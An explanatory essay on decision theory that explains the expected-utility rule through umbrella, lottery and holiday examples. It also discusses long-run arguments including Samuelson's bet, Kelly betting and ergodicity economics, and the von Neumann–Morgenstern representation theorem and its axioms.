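# Maximum expected utility: why follow the rule, and where do its utilities and probabilities come from?

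## What does the rule tell an agent to do?

The principle of maximum expected utility is a rule for choosing between acts whose results are uncertain. An agent who follows it lists the possible results of each available act, gives each result a number for how much the agent wants it, multiplies that number by the result's probability, and adds up the products for each act. The agent then chooses the act with the highest total. Economists, statisticians, philosophers and designers of artificial agents all use the rule, and it is central to decision theory, the study of how beliefs and desires should bear on choice. An agent is anything that can weigh options and act on one of them. Usually that means a person, though the statistician Leonard Savage, whose *Foundations of Statistics* gave the theory much of its modern vocabulary, let "person" include families, corporations and nations.

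### The parts of a decision

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the parts of a decision with someone choosing whether to carry an umbrella on a long walk. The acts are what the walker can do: take the umbrella or leave it at home. The states are the things outside the walker's control that affect the result, in this case whether it rains. An outcome is a description of how things turn out that includes everything the agent cares about. The walker may end up dry but encumbered, dry and unencumbered, or wet.

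Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, defined an act as a function that attaches an outcome to each state. Savage used the example of an omelette to answer two objections that this definition is too simple to describe real choices. A cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and holds a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. The first objection is that the act and the state of the egg don't determine the outcome if the cook doesn't know whether one bad egg would spoil the whole omelette. Savage answered it by dividing the two states (egg good, egg rotten) into four, one for each combination of the egg's condition and whether a bad egg would spoil the omelette. The second objection is that one decision often leads to another. Savage answered it by having the cook choose among whole plans, such as breaking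 the egg into the bowl and having toast if that goes wrong. Savage admitted that nobody could plan a lifetime this way, or even a picnic or a game of chess. In practice, people apply the rule to small, simplified problems.

A lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each, where the probabilities add up to one. If the walker puts the chance of rain at 0.6, then leaving the umbrella at home is a lottery with a 0.6 chance of getting wet and a 0.4 chance of staying dry with nothing to carry. A preference is an agent's ranking of outcomes and lotteries. Decision theorists usually begin with weak preference, which means "at least as good as", and define the rest from it, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015). An agent strictly prefers A to B if it ranks A at least as good as B but not B at least as good as A. If it ranks each at least as good as the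 other, it is indifferent between them.

Utility, finally, is a number that represents an outcome's place in the agent's preferences. For an act A with possible outcomes o₁ to oₙ, the expected utility is

EU(A) = p₁ × U(o₁) + p₂ × U(o₂) + … + pₙ × U(oₙ)

where U(o₁) is the utility of the first outcome and p₁ is its probability if the agent performs A. The probabilities may be objective chances or the agent's own degrees of belief; the arithmetic is the same. If two acts tie for the highest total, either will do.

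Evidential decision theorists weight an outcome by its probability given that the agent performs the act, whereas causal decision theorists weight it by the probabilities of the states in which the act would lead to it. The two methods can give different weights when the act is evidence about the state. Packing an umbrella is not such evidence, and the discussion below does not depend on which method is right.

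### One walk, two sets of utilities

Here is the walker's decision with numbers filled in.

| Act | Rain (0.6) | No rain (0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take umbrella | dry, encumbered: 5 | dry, encumbered: 5 | 5 |
| Leave umbrella | wet: 0 | dry, free: 10 | 4 |

Leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. Taking it has a utility of 5 whatever the weather, so the walker should take it.

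| Act | Rain (0.6) | No rain (0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take umbrella | dry, encumbered: 4 | dry, encumbered: 4 | 4 |
| Leave umbrella | wet: 2 | dry, free: 8 | 4.4 |

This time, leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the agent should leave it at home. The chance of rain and the ranking of the outcomes are the same as before. Staying dry with nothing to carry is still best, carrying the umbrella is second, and getting wet is worst.

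The difference is that the middle outcome is halfway up from the worst outcome to the best in the first table, but only a third of the way up (2 points out of 6) in the second. Leaving the umbrella gives a 0.4 chance of the best outcome and otherwise the worst, so its expected utility is 0.4 of the way up, whatever numbers those two outcomes are given. Carrying the umbrella gives the middle outcome, so it is the better act exactly when that outcome is more than 0.4 of the way up. The tables therefore describe two walkers with different preferences. The first should carry an umbrella whenever rain is more likely than not, and the second, who minds the burden more, only when the chance of rain is above two in three.

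The rule therefore needs more than an ordering of outcomes. An ordinal scale shows only order. On Mohs' scale of mineral hardness, topaz has a higher number than talc because topaz scratches talc, and any other numbers in the same order would work as well. On an interval scale, such as Celsius or Fahrenheit, the differences between numbers also have meaning, although the zero and the size of the unit are conventions. Ten degrees Celsius is 50 Fahrenheit and 20 is 68, so calling the second temperature "twice as hot" is meaningless, but the step from 10 to 20 Celsius equals the step from 20 to 30 Celsius on either scale.

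The rule needs utilities measured on an interval scale and nothing stronger. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, by multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32, is an example of a positive affine transformation, which multiplies every number by the same positive constant and then adds a constant. Since the probabilities in a lottery add up to one, transforming every utility this way transforms every expected utility in the same way, so the ranking of acts cannot change. If the utilities in the first table are doubled and increased by 3, taking the umbrella still has the higher expected utility, by 13 to 11 instead of 5 to 4. Squaring the original utilities also keeps the outcomes in order, but it is not an affine transformation, and the umbrella then has the lower expected utility, by 25 to 40.

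Russell and Song note in *Rational Decisions*, a set of lecture slides on artificial intelligence, that an agent who looks only at the worst case needs only a ranking of the outcomes. This more cautious agent would take the umbrella under both tables. An agent who averages utilities also needs to know how far apart they are.

Whether the distances between utilities are meaningful was once disputed. In the early twentieth century, economists such as Vilfredo Pareto held that choices are the only secure evidence of utility, and that they reveal only an order. Someone who picks tea over coffee and coffee over milk might have utilities of 3, 2 and 1, or equally well 100, 0 and −8. If utilities had only an order, according to the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the rule would be indefensible, because what it recommends would often depend on an arbitrary choice of numbers. In 1926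 the British philosopher Frank Ramsey found a solution, which was to consider choices among lotteries as well. If a walker is indifferent between carrying an umbrella and a coin toss between getting wet and staying dry without one, then carrying the umbrella has a utility halfway between those of the other two outcomes.

If Alice and Bob each assign an outcome a utility of 10, they do not necessarily want it equally, because each person's scale has its own zero and unit.

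### Money and utility

Expected utility differs from expected value, which is the same weighted sum taken over an independently measured quantity, such as dollars or lives saved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes a lottery in which 50% of the tickets pay $100, 30% pay $300 and 20% pay $200. A ticket's expected value is $180, but that doesn't determine how much a particular person should pay for it.

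In a Latin paper of 1738, translated as *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (Bernoulli 1954), the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli imagined a very poor man who gets a lottery ticket with an even chance of paying 20,000 ducats or nothing. The ticket's expected value is 10,000 ducats. Bernoulli thought the poor man would do well to sell it for 9,000, and that a rich man would be foolish to refuse to buy it at that price. If both judgments are right, the ticket is not worth the same to everyone, and a calculation in ducats alone cannot guide both men.

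Bernoulli then proposed that each small gain adds utility in inverse proportion to the wealth its owner already has, which makes utility the logarithm of wealth. Going from 100 ducats to 200 then adds as much utility as going from 100,000 to 200,000. (Bernoulli counted earning power as wealth, including a beggar's ability to beg, so nobody's wealth is zero.) Under this rule, a pauper with 100 ducats should be indifferent between the ticket and about 1,318 ducats in cash, and should readily sell it for 9,000. A buyer paying 9,000 needs a fortune of more than 49,500 ducats for the purchase to raise expected utility.

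The same reasoning explains why people buy insurance that costs more than the average loss. Bernoulli's merchant has goods in Amsterdam that would sell for 10,000 rubles in Petersburg. Five in a hundred ships sink on the route at that time of year, so the average loss is 500 rubles, and the insurer charges 800. By Bernoulli's calculation, the merchant should buy the insurance if the rest of his fortune is less than about 5,043 rubles, and the insurer should offer it only if its own fortune is at least about 14,243. When both conditions hold, the policy raises expected utility for both of them.

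Bernoulli allowed for exceptions to the curve. For example, a prisoner who has 2,000 ducats and needs another 2,000 to buy his freedom may value a gain of 2,000 more than a poorer man outside does. Economists kept the general idea that each additional unit of a good tends to add less utility than the one before, and they called it diminishing marginal utility.

Bernoulli took it as beyond doubt that a thousand ducats mean more to a pauper than to a rich man. This compares utilities across two people, which the modern view of scales does not allow. The ticket example does not need that comparison, because whether the pauper should sell and whether the rich man should buy each depend on distances along that person's own scale.

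### What kind of rule it is

Classical utilitarians such as Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill used "utility" for pleasure or happiness. Most decision theorists today use it only for a measure of preference, and a preference can be for anything. Savage's list of what might figure in an outcome includes money, health, the approval of friends, the well-being of others and the will of God. A parent who would rather die than let a child die can follow the rule, and so can someone who gives money to charity instead of spending it on lavish dinners. The rule concerns how to act on the aims and beliefs an agent already has, not which aims to have. Two people with different aims may therefore both be right to make opposite choices about the umbrella, even if they agree about the weather.

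Following the rule also doesn't require calculation, because the rule constrains the choice, however the agent reaches it. Russell and Song give the example of a lookup table for perfect noughts and crosses, which lists a best move for every position and contains no utilities or probabilities.

Philosophers who defend the rule mean it as a norm for how an agent should choose. Economists have often used the same mathematics to describe or predict how people do choose. But typical individuals do not conform to it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, and economists have developed many other descriptive theories in response. Defenders of the rule usually reply that people's failure to follow a norm does not refute it, any more than common errors in arithmetic refute arithmetic. Savage asked readers to test each principle by considering how they would react if they caught themselves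 violating it.

The statistician Glenn Shafer thought this reply too quick. In *Savage Revisited* (1986), he argued that Savage's case for the norm itself relies on assumptions that experiments have refuted. The objection has some force, because how people react when they notice they have violated the rule is a question of fact, and some may stand by their choice. That does not make the rule wrong, but its defenders cannot entirely ignore the evidence about real choices.

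### From Bernoulli to Savage

Economists were slow to accept Bernoulli's proposal, which was also meant to deal with the St Petersburg game, a gamble with infinite expected winnings. Zappia (2026), in *Ramsey and Expected Utility Theory*, recounts that William Stanley Jevons and Alfred Marshall accepted diminishing marginal utility but rejected averaging utilities, because they could not see how to separate the utility of the prizes from the pleasure or displeasure of gambling. Ramsey's 1926 essay, published posthumously in 1931, showed how to measure a person's beliefs and desires together from their choices, but economists neglected it for about twenty years. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern derived expected utility from a few axioms on preference, taking the probabilities as known. In 1954 Savage extended the result to agents who have only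 their own degrees of belief to rely on.

It isn't obvious why the walker in the umbrella example should average over outcomes, when worst-case reasoning is simpler and needs less information. The example also assumes a 0.6 chance of rain and utilities of 5, 0 and 10 without giving a source for them. We can at least say that a human walker had preferences before anyone wrote down a number, but a machine's utilities have to come from somewhere else. In Russell and Song's account, the machine's designers hard-wire them and let the behaviour emerge. The slides follow this with a question for students about why agents shouldn't pick their own utilities.

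## Does following the rule pay off in the long run?

The oldest argument for judging gambles by their average outcome is that doing so leaves one better off if one does it often enough. Suppose a fair coin toss wins a player $200 on heads and loses $100 on tails. The expected gain is $50. No single toss can produce that amount, but the average gain over many tosses will very probably be close to it. This follows from the law of large numbers, a theorem about independent repetitions of the same gamble. As the number of repetitions grows, the probability that the average falls within any given distance of the expected value approaches one.

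Suppose another person takes a sure $40 each round. After 100 rounds, the coin-tosser has a 76% chance of being ahead of that person. After 1,000 rounds the chance is 98%, and after 10,000 the chance of being behind is less than one in a billion. The same pattern holds for any two policies with different expectations, so someone who keeps choosing the option with the higher expectation will almost surely end up with more.

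The argument works only if there are many trials, the trials are independent and the expectation is finite. The player also has to survive the losses, and the gains have to add up from one trial to the next.

### Where the conditions fail

Some of these conditions can fail even in a casino. The St Petersburg game, for example, has an infinite expectation. In the coin-toss game, every toss is favourable, but a player who brings only $300 has about a 24% chance of eventually going broke and being unable to keep playing to benefit from the good average.

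Outside the casino, trials often depend on one another. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if one course of antibiotics fails, the next is more likely to fail too, because resistant bacteria have had a chance to spread. Many important choices also don't come in long series. People choose a career or a spouse a few times at most, and the options differ each time.

A defender of the rule can reply that a life contains thousands of different gambles, and that versions of the law of large numbers cover gambles that differ from one another, as long as a few large ones don't outweigh the rest. This is a good reason to follow the rule for small decisions, such as whether to buy an extended warranty on a kettle, but a poor one for choosing a career, because the stakes of that one choice can outweigh those of all the small ones combined.

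Finally, the law makes a good result very probable but not certain, and how much that matters depends on how bad the improbable result would be.

### Samuelson's colleague

The $200-or-$100 toss comes from the economist Paul Samuelson, who recalled in *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963) that he had offered it to some colleagues over lunch. One of them refused because he would feel a $100 loss more than a $200 gain, but said he would accept if he could make 100 such bets. The law of large numbers would then make him almost certain to come out ahead.

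He was right about the odds. He needed only 34 correct calls in 100 to make a profit, and the chance of getting fewer is about 1 in 2,300. But Samuelson argued that nobody who maximises expected utility could both refuse one toss and accept 100. If the colleague would refuse a single toss whatever he had won or lost so far, then after 99 tosses he would rather stop than make the last one, so 100 tosses are worse for him than 99. By the same reasoning, 99 are worse than 98, and so on down to none. The actual bet bound him to all 100 tosses, but losing the freedom to stop can't make the deal better.

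The proof assumes that he would refuse a single toss at every level of wealth he might reach during the sequence, which here runs from $10,000 below his present wealth to $20,000 above it. Samuelson included this condition in the theorem and warned in a footnote against applying the result where it doesn't hold.

Without the condition, the colleague's answers can be consistent. Suppose that each dollar below his present wealth counts four times as much as each dollar above it. One toss then changes his expected utility by ½ × 200 − ½ × 400 = −100, so he refuses. Two tosses change it by −50, so he refuses those too. Three change it by +37.5, so he accepts. This matches everything Samuelson reported, including that the colleague would have turned down two tosses. The theorem doesn't apply because he would accept a single toss if he were $100 richer and still measured losses from his original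 wealth.

A utility curve with a sharp kink at exactly today's wealth is rather convenient, however. Whelan (2024), in *Samuelson’s Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*, considered smooth curves on which people become steadily more willing to take a given risk as they get richer, which is what economists usually assume. Whelan proved for small bets, and found by calculation for some larger ones, that people with such curves who refuse one toss should refuse several, even without Samuelson's assumption. For example, someone whose utility is −1 divided by wealth will accept one of Samuelson's tosses with $401, but needs $1,103 to accept eleven. (Eleven losses would cost $1,100, so the higher figure mostly reflects the danger of having almost nothing left.)

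Samuelson suspected that his colleague had confused adding risks with dividing them. Over 100 tosses, the average gain per toss becomes steadier, but the total becomes more uncertain. Its standard deviation, a measure of the typical swing, rises from $150 to $1,500. The colleague should have asked for 100 tosses at $2 to $1, which have the same $50 expected gain as one toss at $200 to $100 but a standard deviation of only $15. Likewise, each owner's risk falls when more owners share the same ships, but an insurance company doesn't reduce its total risk by insuring more ships.

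The colleague may instead have been following a different rule, that of choosing whichever option is more likely to leave one better off. Samuelson showed that this rule can produce circular preferences, which makes it a shaky basis for choice. Suppose X offers a 51% chance of winning $1 and a 49% chance of losing $100, while Z independently offers a 51% chance of losing $1 and a 49% chance of winning $100. The rule ranks X above doing nothing and doing nothing above Z, but it also ranks Z above X, because Z does worse only when X wins and Z loses, which happens about 26% of the time.

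### Staking the winnings again

So far the stakes have been fixed. The physicists Ole Peters and Murray Gell-Mann made famous a bet whose stake grows and shrinks with the player's wealth. In their paper *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014), a fair coin raises wealth by 50% on heads and cuts it by 40% on tails. Expected wealth grows by 5% a round, since the average of 1.5 and 0.6 is 1.05.

The earlier argument applies if a player keeps making this bet with a fixed stake, because the gains add. But if the player stakes their whole fortune on every toss, the gains multiply, so one head and one tail, in either order, turn $100 into $90. After 100 rounds, players who started with $100 have an average of about $13,150, but the median player, with 50 heads and 50 tails, has 52 cents. Only 14% of players finish with more than they started with. More than half of the average comes from the roughly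 one player in 60,000 who gets at least 71 heads.

In *Capital Games and Growth Equilibria*, Abramowitz (2025) distinguishes between playing many of these games side by side, each with its own stake, and playing them one after another. Side by side, gains in some games offset losses in others. In sequence, a single pot of money carries over from each game to the next. Peters and Gell-Mann point out that Chernoff and Moses missed this difference in their textbook when they advised readers to repeat any game with a favourable expectation, saying that their money was bound to increase.

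The law of large numbers still holds here, but it applies to the logarithm of wealth rather than to wealth itself, because taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition. The logarithm's expected change per toss is ½(ln 1.5 + ln 0.6), or about −0.053, which corresponds to losing about 5% of wealth per toss.

A player can do better by betting only part of the money. In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out how much. As *Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited* recounts, Kelly saw that a gambler who maximises expected wealth puts everything on the best bet in every round, and goes broke the first time it loses. The Kelly rule is to choose the stake that maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. *A Quantum Double-or-Nothing Game* gives the simplest case: on a double-or-nothing coin that lands heads with probability p, the gambler should stake a fraction 2p − 1, so 20% if heads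 has a 60% chance. In the 50/40 bet, the right fraction is a quarter. These are the results after 100 rounds for players who start with $100:

| Stake each round | Average wealth | Median wealth | Chance of finishing ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | $13,150 | $0.52 | 14% |
| A quarter | $346 | $186 | 69% |

If the game goes on long enough, a Kelly gambler will almost surely overtake anyone who keeps to an essentially different strategy, and stay ahead, but this can take a long time. In *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, Ziemba (2016) describes a simulation in which gamblers started with $1,000 and made 700 bets, each with an expected profit of 14% on the stake. Of 1,000 Kelly gamblers, 166 multiplied their money more than a hundredfold, but 130 finished no richer than they started, and the unluckiest had $18 left. When the gamblers staked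 half as much, only 46 failed to make a profit, but only one made a hundredfold gain. Ziemba accepts Samuelson's theoretical objections to the Kelly rule and still recommends it, often with smaller stakes, to investors who can make many favourable bets.

### Growth or utility

Peters draws a much broader conclusion from the 50/40 bet. An expectation averages over every way the coins might fall, but a real player gets only one sequence of tosses. Peters and Gell-Mann therefore propose judging gambles by how fast wealth grows over time, without a utility function. This means maximising expected money when gains add up, and the expected logarithm of wealth when they multiply. On this view, Bernoulli's logarithm reflects how wealth compounds, not how much people value extra money.

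Peters's approach is called "ergodicity economics", after the term "ergodic", which describes a quantity whose average over time equals its average over possible outcomes. In *The time interpretation of expected utility theory*, Peters and Adamou (2018) object to the standard theory on the grounds that "expected utility maximisers don't maximise utility". Someone whose utility equals their wealth will accept the 50/40 bet every time and almost surely lose nearly everything. Peters and Adamou show that the two approaches agree only when the utility function fits the way the agent's wealth changes.

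Economists reply that growth is one aim among many. In Toda (2023), *‘Ergodicity Economics’ is Pseudoscience*, an investor divides money between a safe asset and a risky one. Suppose the safe asset returns 2% a year, and the risky one returns 6% on average with a volatility of 20%. To maximise growth, or equivalently expected logarithmic utility, the investor should put everything into the risky asset. An investor with twice the relative risk aversion, which measures how sharply a utility curve bends, should put in only half. Neither calculation depends on how long the money is invested, so the two investors should choose differently even over a long horizon. Ross (1999) observed that advocates of growth are in effect calling every utility function except the logarithm irrational.

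In *Why we should not make mean log of wealth big* (1979), Samuelson conceded that someone who maximises the expected logarithm of wealth will almost certainly end up richer than him in the long run, but he still chose according to his own taste for risk. He was entitled to, because the better stake in the table above depends on how much weight someone gives the rare fortunes compared with the common losses.

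*Economists' views on the ergodicity problem* (Doctor, Wakker and Wang, 2020) gives a more extreme case. A person with $10,000 faces three rounds of one of two processes. Process A divides wealth by 1,000 each round, leaving far less than a cent. Process B multiplies wealth by ten each round, except for a 1 in 10,000 chance of dividing it by a number with 200,000 zeros. B almost certainly leaves the person with $10 million, but its average growth rate is lower than A's. B is plainly the better choice for three rounds, though it would probably be a disaster over tens of thousands. The example counts equally against an unqualified logarithmic utility, which would also favour A.

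Peters and Gell-Mann regard one-off gambles as artificial because any gamble affects what a person can do next. For example, someone who loses a house can't bet it again. This is a good reason not to judge bets in isolation, but the standard theory can account for it, since an outcome covers everything the agent cares about, including the opportunities that remain.

Some evidence suggests that people adapt to the way their wealth changes. In an experiment reported in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* (Meder, Rabe, Morville and colleagues, 2021), subjects behaved roughly as if they had logarithmic utility when gains multiplied and linear utility when gains added up. This counts somewhat against Toda's charge that Peters's approach produces few testable predictions. Doctor and colleagues, who examined an early version of the study, object that the analysis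 treated each of 312 rounds as a separate choice, although subjects were paid only for the combined result of ten. They also think multiplying gains are harder to assess, and that difficulty alone could make people cautious. Either way, the experiment concerns how people choose, and an agent might still have good reasons to want something other than growth.

### Utility is not a stock

One way to rescue the long-run argument is to apply it to utility instead of money, but this assumes that utilities add up across trials. If they did, an agent who maximises expected utility in many independent trials would almost surely end up with more utility. Often they don't. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, $10 million from ten games of roulette is not worth ten times as much as $1 million from one.

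The problem is worse if utility only represents preferences between lotteries, because the zero of the scale is then a convention, and the choice of zero can change which policy has the higher total. Suppose a cautious policy leads to 100 outcomes with a utility of 1 each, and a risky policy leads to 50 outcomes with a utility of 3 each before the agent goes broke. The totals are 100 and 150. Adding 10 to every utility leaves the agent's preferences between lotteries unchanged, but the totals become 1,100 and 650, so the cautious policy now has the higher total.

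One could instead assign a single utility to a whole life, with all its gains and losses. Then there is no need to add up the utilities of separate gains and losses, but the agent has only one life, so there is only one trial, and the law of large numbers applies only to many.

In a passage that Abramowitz quotes, von Neumann and Morgenstern wrote that they had practically defined utility as the thing "for which the calculus of mathematical expectations is legitimate". On that definition, "more utility in the long run" doesn't refer to anything an agent could save up or count. The slogan from Peters and Adamou is much less persuasive for the same reason. Someone who values every dollar equally and stakes everything on the 50/40 bet will probably end up poor, but they took the lottery they preferred. Utility might accumulate if it were a real quantity, such as an amount of pleasure, but if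 it only represents preferences, the case for averaging has to start from what it is reasonable to prefer.

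## Why average utilities rather than use some other number?

Even if every outcome has a utility, we can still ask why the average of those utilities should decide the choice. A cautious person might instead judge an act by its worst outcome, and a bolder person might cube every utility before averaging. Russell and Song ask their students how we know that averaging even makes sense.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern answered this question by starting with an agent's preferences between lotteries rather than with utilities. They set out a few conditions for those preferences to meet and proved that any agent who meets them ranks lotteries by the average of certain numbers. They also showed how to find those numbers. Decision theorists call the conditions axioms and this kind of result a representation theorem.

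### The four axioms

In the table below, A, B and C are lotteries, and an outcome that is certain also counts as a lottery. A ≿ B means the agent finds A at least as good as B, A ≻ B means it strictly prefers A to B, and A ~ B means it is indifferent between them. The mixture pA + (1 − p)C gives A with probability p and C otherwise. The versions here follow the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

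| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | A ≿ B or B ≿ A | Of any two lotteries, at least one is as good as the other |
| Transitivity | If A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then A ≿ C | Whatever is as good as B is as good as anything B is as good as |
| Continuity | If A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then B ~ pA + (1 − p)C for some p from 0 to 1 | A middling lottery is exactly as good as some mixture of a better and a worse one |
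| Independence | If 0 < p ≤ 1, then A ≿ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≿ pB + (1 − p)C | Mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking unchanged |

The proof relies mostly on the independence axiom, which critics attack more than the other axioms. Suppose a traveller prefers Paris to Rome and must name one of them before a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, she goes to the city she named. If it lands tails, she goes to a remote village. Independence requires her to name Paris, because the tails result is the same whichever city she names and so seems to give her no reason to change her mind. Critics reply that a person may reasonably care about how good and bad results combine in a gamble, and not only about each result by itself.

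*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* lists a fifth condition, the reduction of compound lotteries. The agent must be indifferent between two lotteries that give the same outcomes with the same overall probabilities, even if one takes two draws and the other takes one. The notation in the table assumes this condition, because it treats a lottery as only a list of outcomes and probabilities. Someone who enjoys the suspense of a second draw would violate the condition, unless the suspense counts as part of the outcome.

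### From preferences to utilities

Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, illustrates the construction with holidays in Paris, Rome and a remote village, ranked from best to worst. Because the zero and unit of the scale are conventions, we can give Paris a utility of 1 and the village 0. To find Rome's utility, we offer the traveller a choice between Rome for certain and a lottery that gives her Paris with probability p and the village otherwise. She takes the lottery if p is 1 and Rome if p is 0, so by continuity she is indifferent at some value of p in between. If that value is 0.7, Rome has a utility of 0.7.

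Only one value of p can have this property, because an agent who obeys independence always prefers a larger chance of the better prize. Let L(p) be the lottery that gives Paris with probability p and otherwise the village. The traveller prefers Paris to the village, and by independence this preference survives mixing each with the village, so L(p) ≻ village for any p above 0. Now take a smaller probability, q. L(q) is the same as getting L(p) with probability q/p and otherwise the village. L(p) is the same as getting L(p) with probability q/p and otherwise L(p) again. The two differ only in the "otherwise" part, where the traveller prefers L(p) to the village, so by independence L(p) ≻ L(q).

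Now suppose the traveller can have one of two raffle tickets:

| Ticket | Paris | Rome | Village |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| Blue | 0% | 90% | 10% |

The choice isn't obvious, because the red ticket gives her a chance of Paris but also doubles the chance of the village. Since Rome is exactly as good to her as L(0.7), by independence she can replace Rome with L(0.7) on both tickets without making either better or worse. Each ticket then leads only to Paris or the village. The chance of Paris is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.65 with the red ticket and 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 with the blue one. A larger chance of Paris is better, so the modified red ticket is better than the modified blue one, and by transitivity the original red ticket is better than the original blue one.

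The figures 0.65 and 0.63 are also the expected utilities of the two tickets. With any finite number of outcomes, replacing each outcome with an equally good two-prize lottery gives the best prize a total chance equal to the original lottery's expected utility. The agent should average utilities because each utility found this way is a probability of getting the best prize, and multiplying the probabilities along each route to that prize, then adding the products, gives its total chance.

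According to *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, any two outcomes that the agent ranks unequally can serve as 0 and 1, so the construction doesn't need a best and a worst outcome. Let the village be 0 and Paris be 1. If the traveller is indifferent between Paris for certain and a coin toss between a world cruise and the village, the cruise has a utility of 2, because half of 2 is 1. In general, if she is indifferent between Paris and a lottery with probability x of the cruise and otherwise the village, the cruise has a utility of 1/x. Outcomes worse than the village get negative numbers. If she is indifferent between the village and a lottery with probability x of Paris and otherwise a week in jail, jail has a utility of −x/(1 − x).

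Once the two reference numbers are in place, the preferences fix all the others. Suppose V is another utility function whose averages also match the traveller's preferences. Each outcome o is as good to her as the lottery L(U(o)), so V must give the two the same value:

V(o) = U(o) × V(Paris) + (1 − U(o)) × V(village)

Rearranging gives

V(o) = [V(Paris) − V(village)] × U(o) + V(village)

The part in brackets is a positive constant, because she prefers Paris to the village, and the last term is a constant too. V is therefore a positive affine transformation of U. If V gives Paris 5 and the village 1, it must give Rome 3.8.

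Computers have checked proofs of the theorem. Parsert and Kaliszyk published one in *Von-Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Theorem* (2018), and Li published another in 2025, written in Lean, a language in which a program verifies every step. Li's proof is valid, but its continuity axiom is too strong. The axiom applies even when the middle lottery is as good as the best one, and in that case it requires some mixture of Paris and the village to be strictly better than Paris. Independence rules that out, so only an agent who is indifferent between everything can satisfy Li's axioms. The theorem still holds with the continuity axiom in the table above. But a proof checker can confirm only that a conclusion follows from the axioms it is given, so people still have to check that the axioms are the right ones.

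### Worst cases and cubes

By the theorem, every rule for ranking lotteries either amounts to averaging some utility function or violates at least one of the axioms. Some of the newcomer's alternatives are averaging rules of this kind, and others violate an axiom.

Judging lotteries by their worst outcome violates continuity. A traveller who judges this way considers any lottery with some chance of the village no better than the village. She therefore ranks L(p) below Rome for every p below 1, but above Rome when p equals 1, because L(1) is Paris. No value of p makes her indifferent between L(p) and Rome.

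The worst-case rule also violates independence. She strictly prefers Paris to Rome, so she should strictly prefer an even chance of Paris or the village to an even chance of Rome or the village. But the village is the worst outcome of both gambles, so the rule makes her indifferent between them. In the coin-toss example, she wouldn't mind which city she named, even though she likes Paris better and naming it has no downside.

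She can repair this second fault by choosing the lottery with the smallest chance of the village, and breaking ties in favour of the higher chance of Paris. The revised rule obeys independence but still violates continuity, because she would give up Rome for a chance of Paris only if there were no chance of the village. Refusing to accept even a one-in-a-billion chance of the worst outcome looks absurd if that outcome is a dull holiday. Refusal may seem more reasonable if the worst outcome is death, but people accept a small chance of death for a small benefit when they cross a road to buy a coffee.

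Ranking lotteries by their median outcome also fails, because it violates independence. A lottery with a 60% chance of Paris and a 40% chance of the village has Paris as its median, so it ranks equal to Paris for certain. Suppose we mix each of these with the village, leaving a 60% chance of getting the original lottery. The first then has a 36% chance of Paris, so its median is the village, while the second has a 60% chance of Paris, so its median is still Paris. The two no longer rank equally, as independence requires.

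Averaging the cubes of utilities, by contrast, satisfies all four axioms, because it is the same rule applied to a different utility function. Cubing the traveller's utilities of 0, 0.7 and 1 gives 0, 0.343 and 1. Someone who averages these cubes would choose a 60% chance of Paris over a certain trip to Rome. This traveller needs a 70% chance of Paris before she will give up Rome, so averaging the cubes gets her preferences wrong. If she had needed only a 34.3% chance, Rome's utility would already have been 0.343, without any cubing.

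Cubing also makes the advice depend on where the scale starts. Adding 2 to each of the traveller's utilities makes no difference to an agent who averages them, but it changes the cubes to 8, 19.683 and 27. The cubes for a 60% chance of Paris now average 19.4, which is less than Rome's 19.683, so the cubing rule recommends Rome where it previously recommended the gamble. The rule needs numbers with a natural zero, and utilities built from preferences don't have one.

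The newcomer can raise the challenge again if the original numbers measured something real before anyone asked about lotteries, such as how intensely the traveller wants each holiday. It would then be reasonable to ask why the traveller should choose by the average of those intensities rather than the average of their cubes.

### What do the numbers measure?

*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* sets out an argument for the rule with three premises. The first is that a rational agent's preferences satisfy the axioms. The second is that an agent whose preferences satisfy the axioms ranks lotteries by the average of some utility function. The third is that this function is the agent's true utility function. It follows that a rational agent ranks lotteries by expected utility. The theorem establishes only the second premise. The third is a claim about what utility is, and philosophers disagree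 about it.

Constructivists, whose view the philosophers James Dreier and Lara Buchak have both written about, hold that an agent's preferences define its utility function. This makes the claim true by definition, but it also means that utility can no longer explain or justify a preference. If "Rome has a utility of 0.7" just means that the traveller is indifferent between Rome and a 70% chance of Paris, then it can't be the reason she is indifferent.

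Realists, including the economist Maurice Allais and the philosopher Paul Weirich, think that utility corresponds to something in the agent, such as strength of desire or how good an outcome seems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the two views can overlap, since a person could believe that strength of desire is real and also that preferences alone determine it. The views conflict when realists accept evidence besides preferences, for instance the traveller's own sense of how much she wants to see Rome.

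A constructivist can reply that utility was never supposed to justify preferences, and that rationality requires only consistency, which the axioms define. The rule still has content, because preferences can fail to fit it. An agent might prefer Paris to Rome but prefer Rome to every lottery between Paris and the village, in which case the construction can't assign Rome a utility. The rule can also be useful to an agent who satisfies the axioms. If there are ten outcomes and two have utilities fixed at 0 and 1, eight comparisons determine the other utilities, which then determine the choice between any two of infinitely many lotteries. The traveller who was unsure about the raffle tickets could work out her answer from a single simpler preference.

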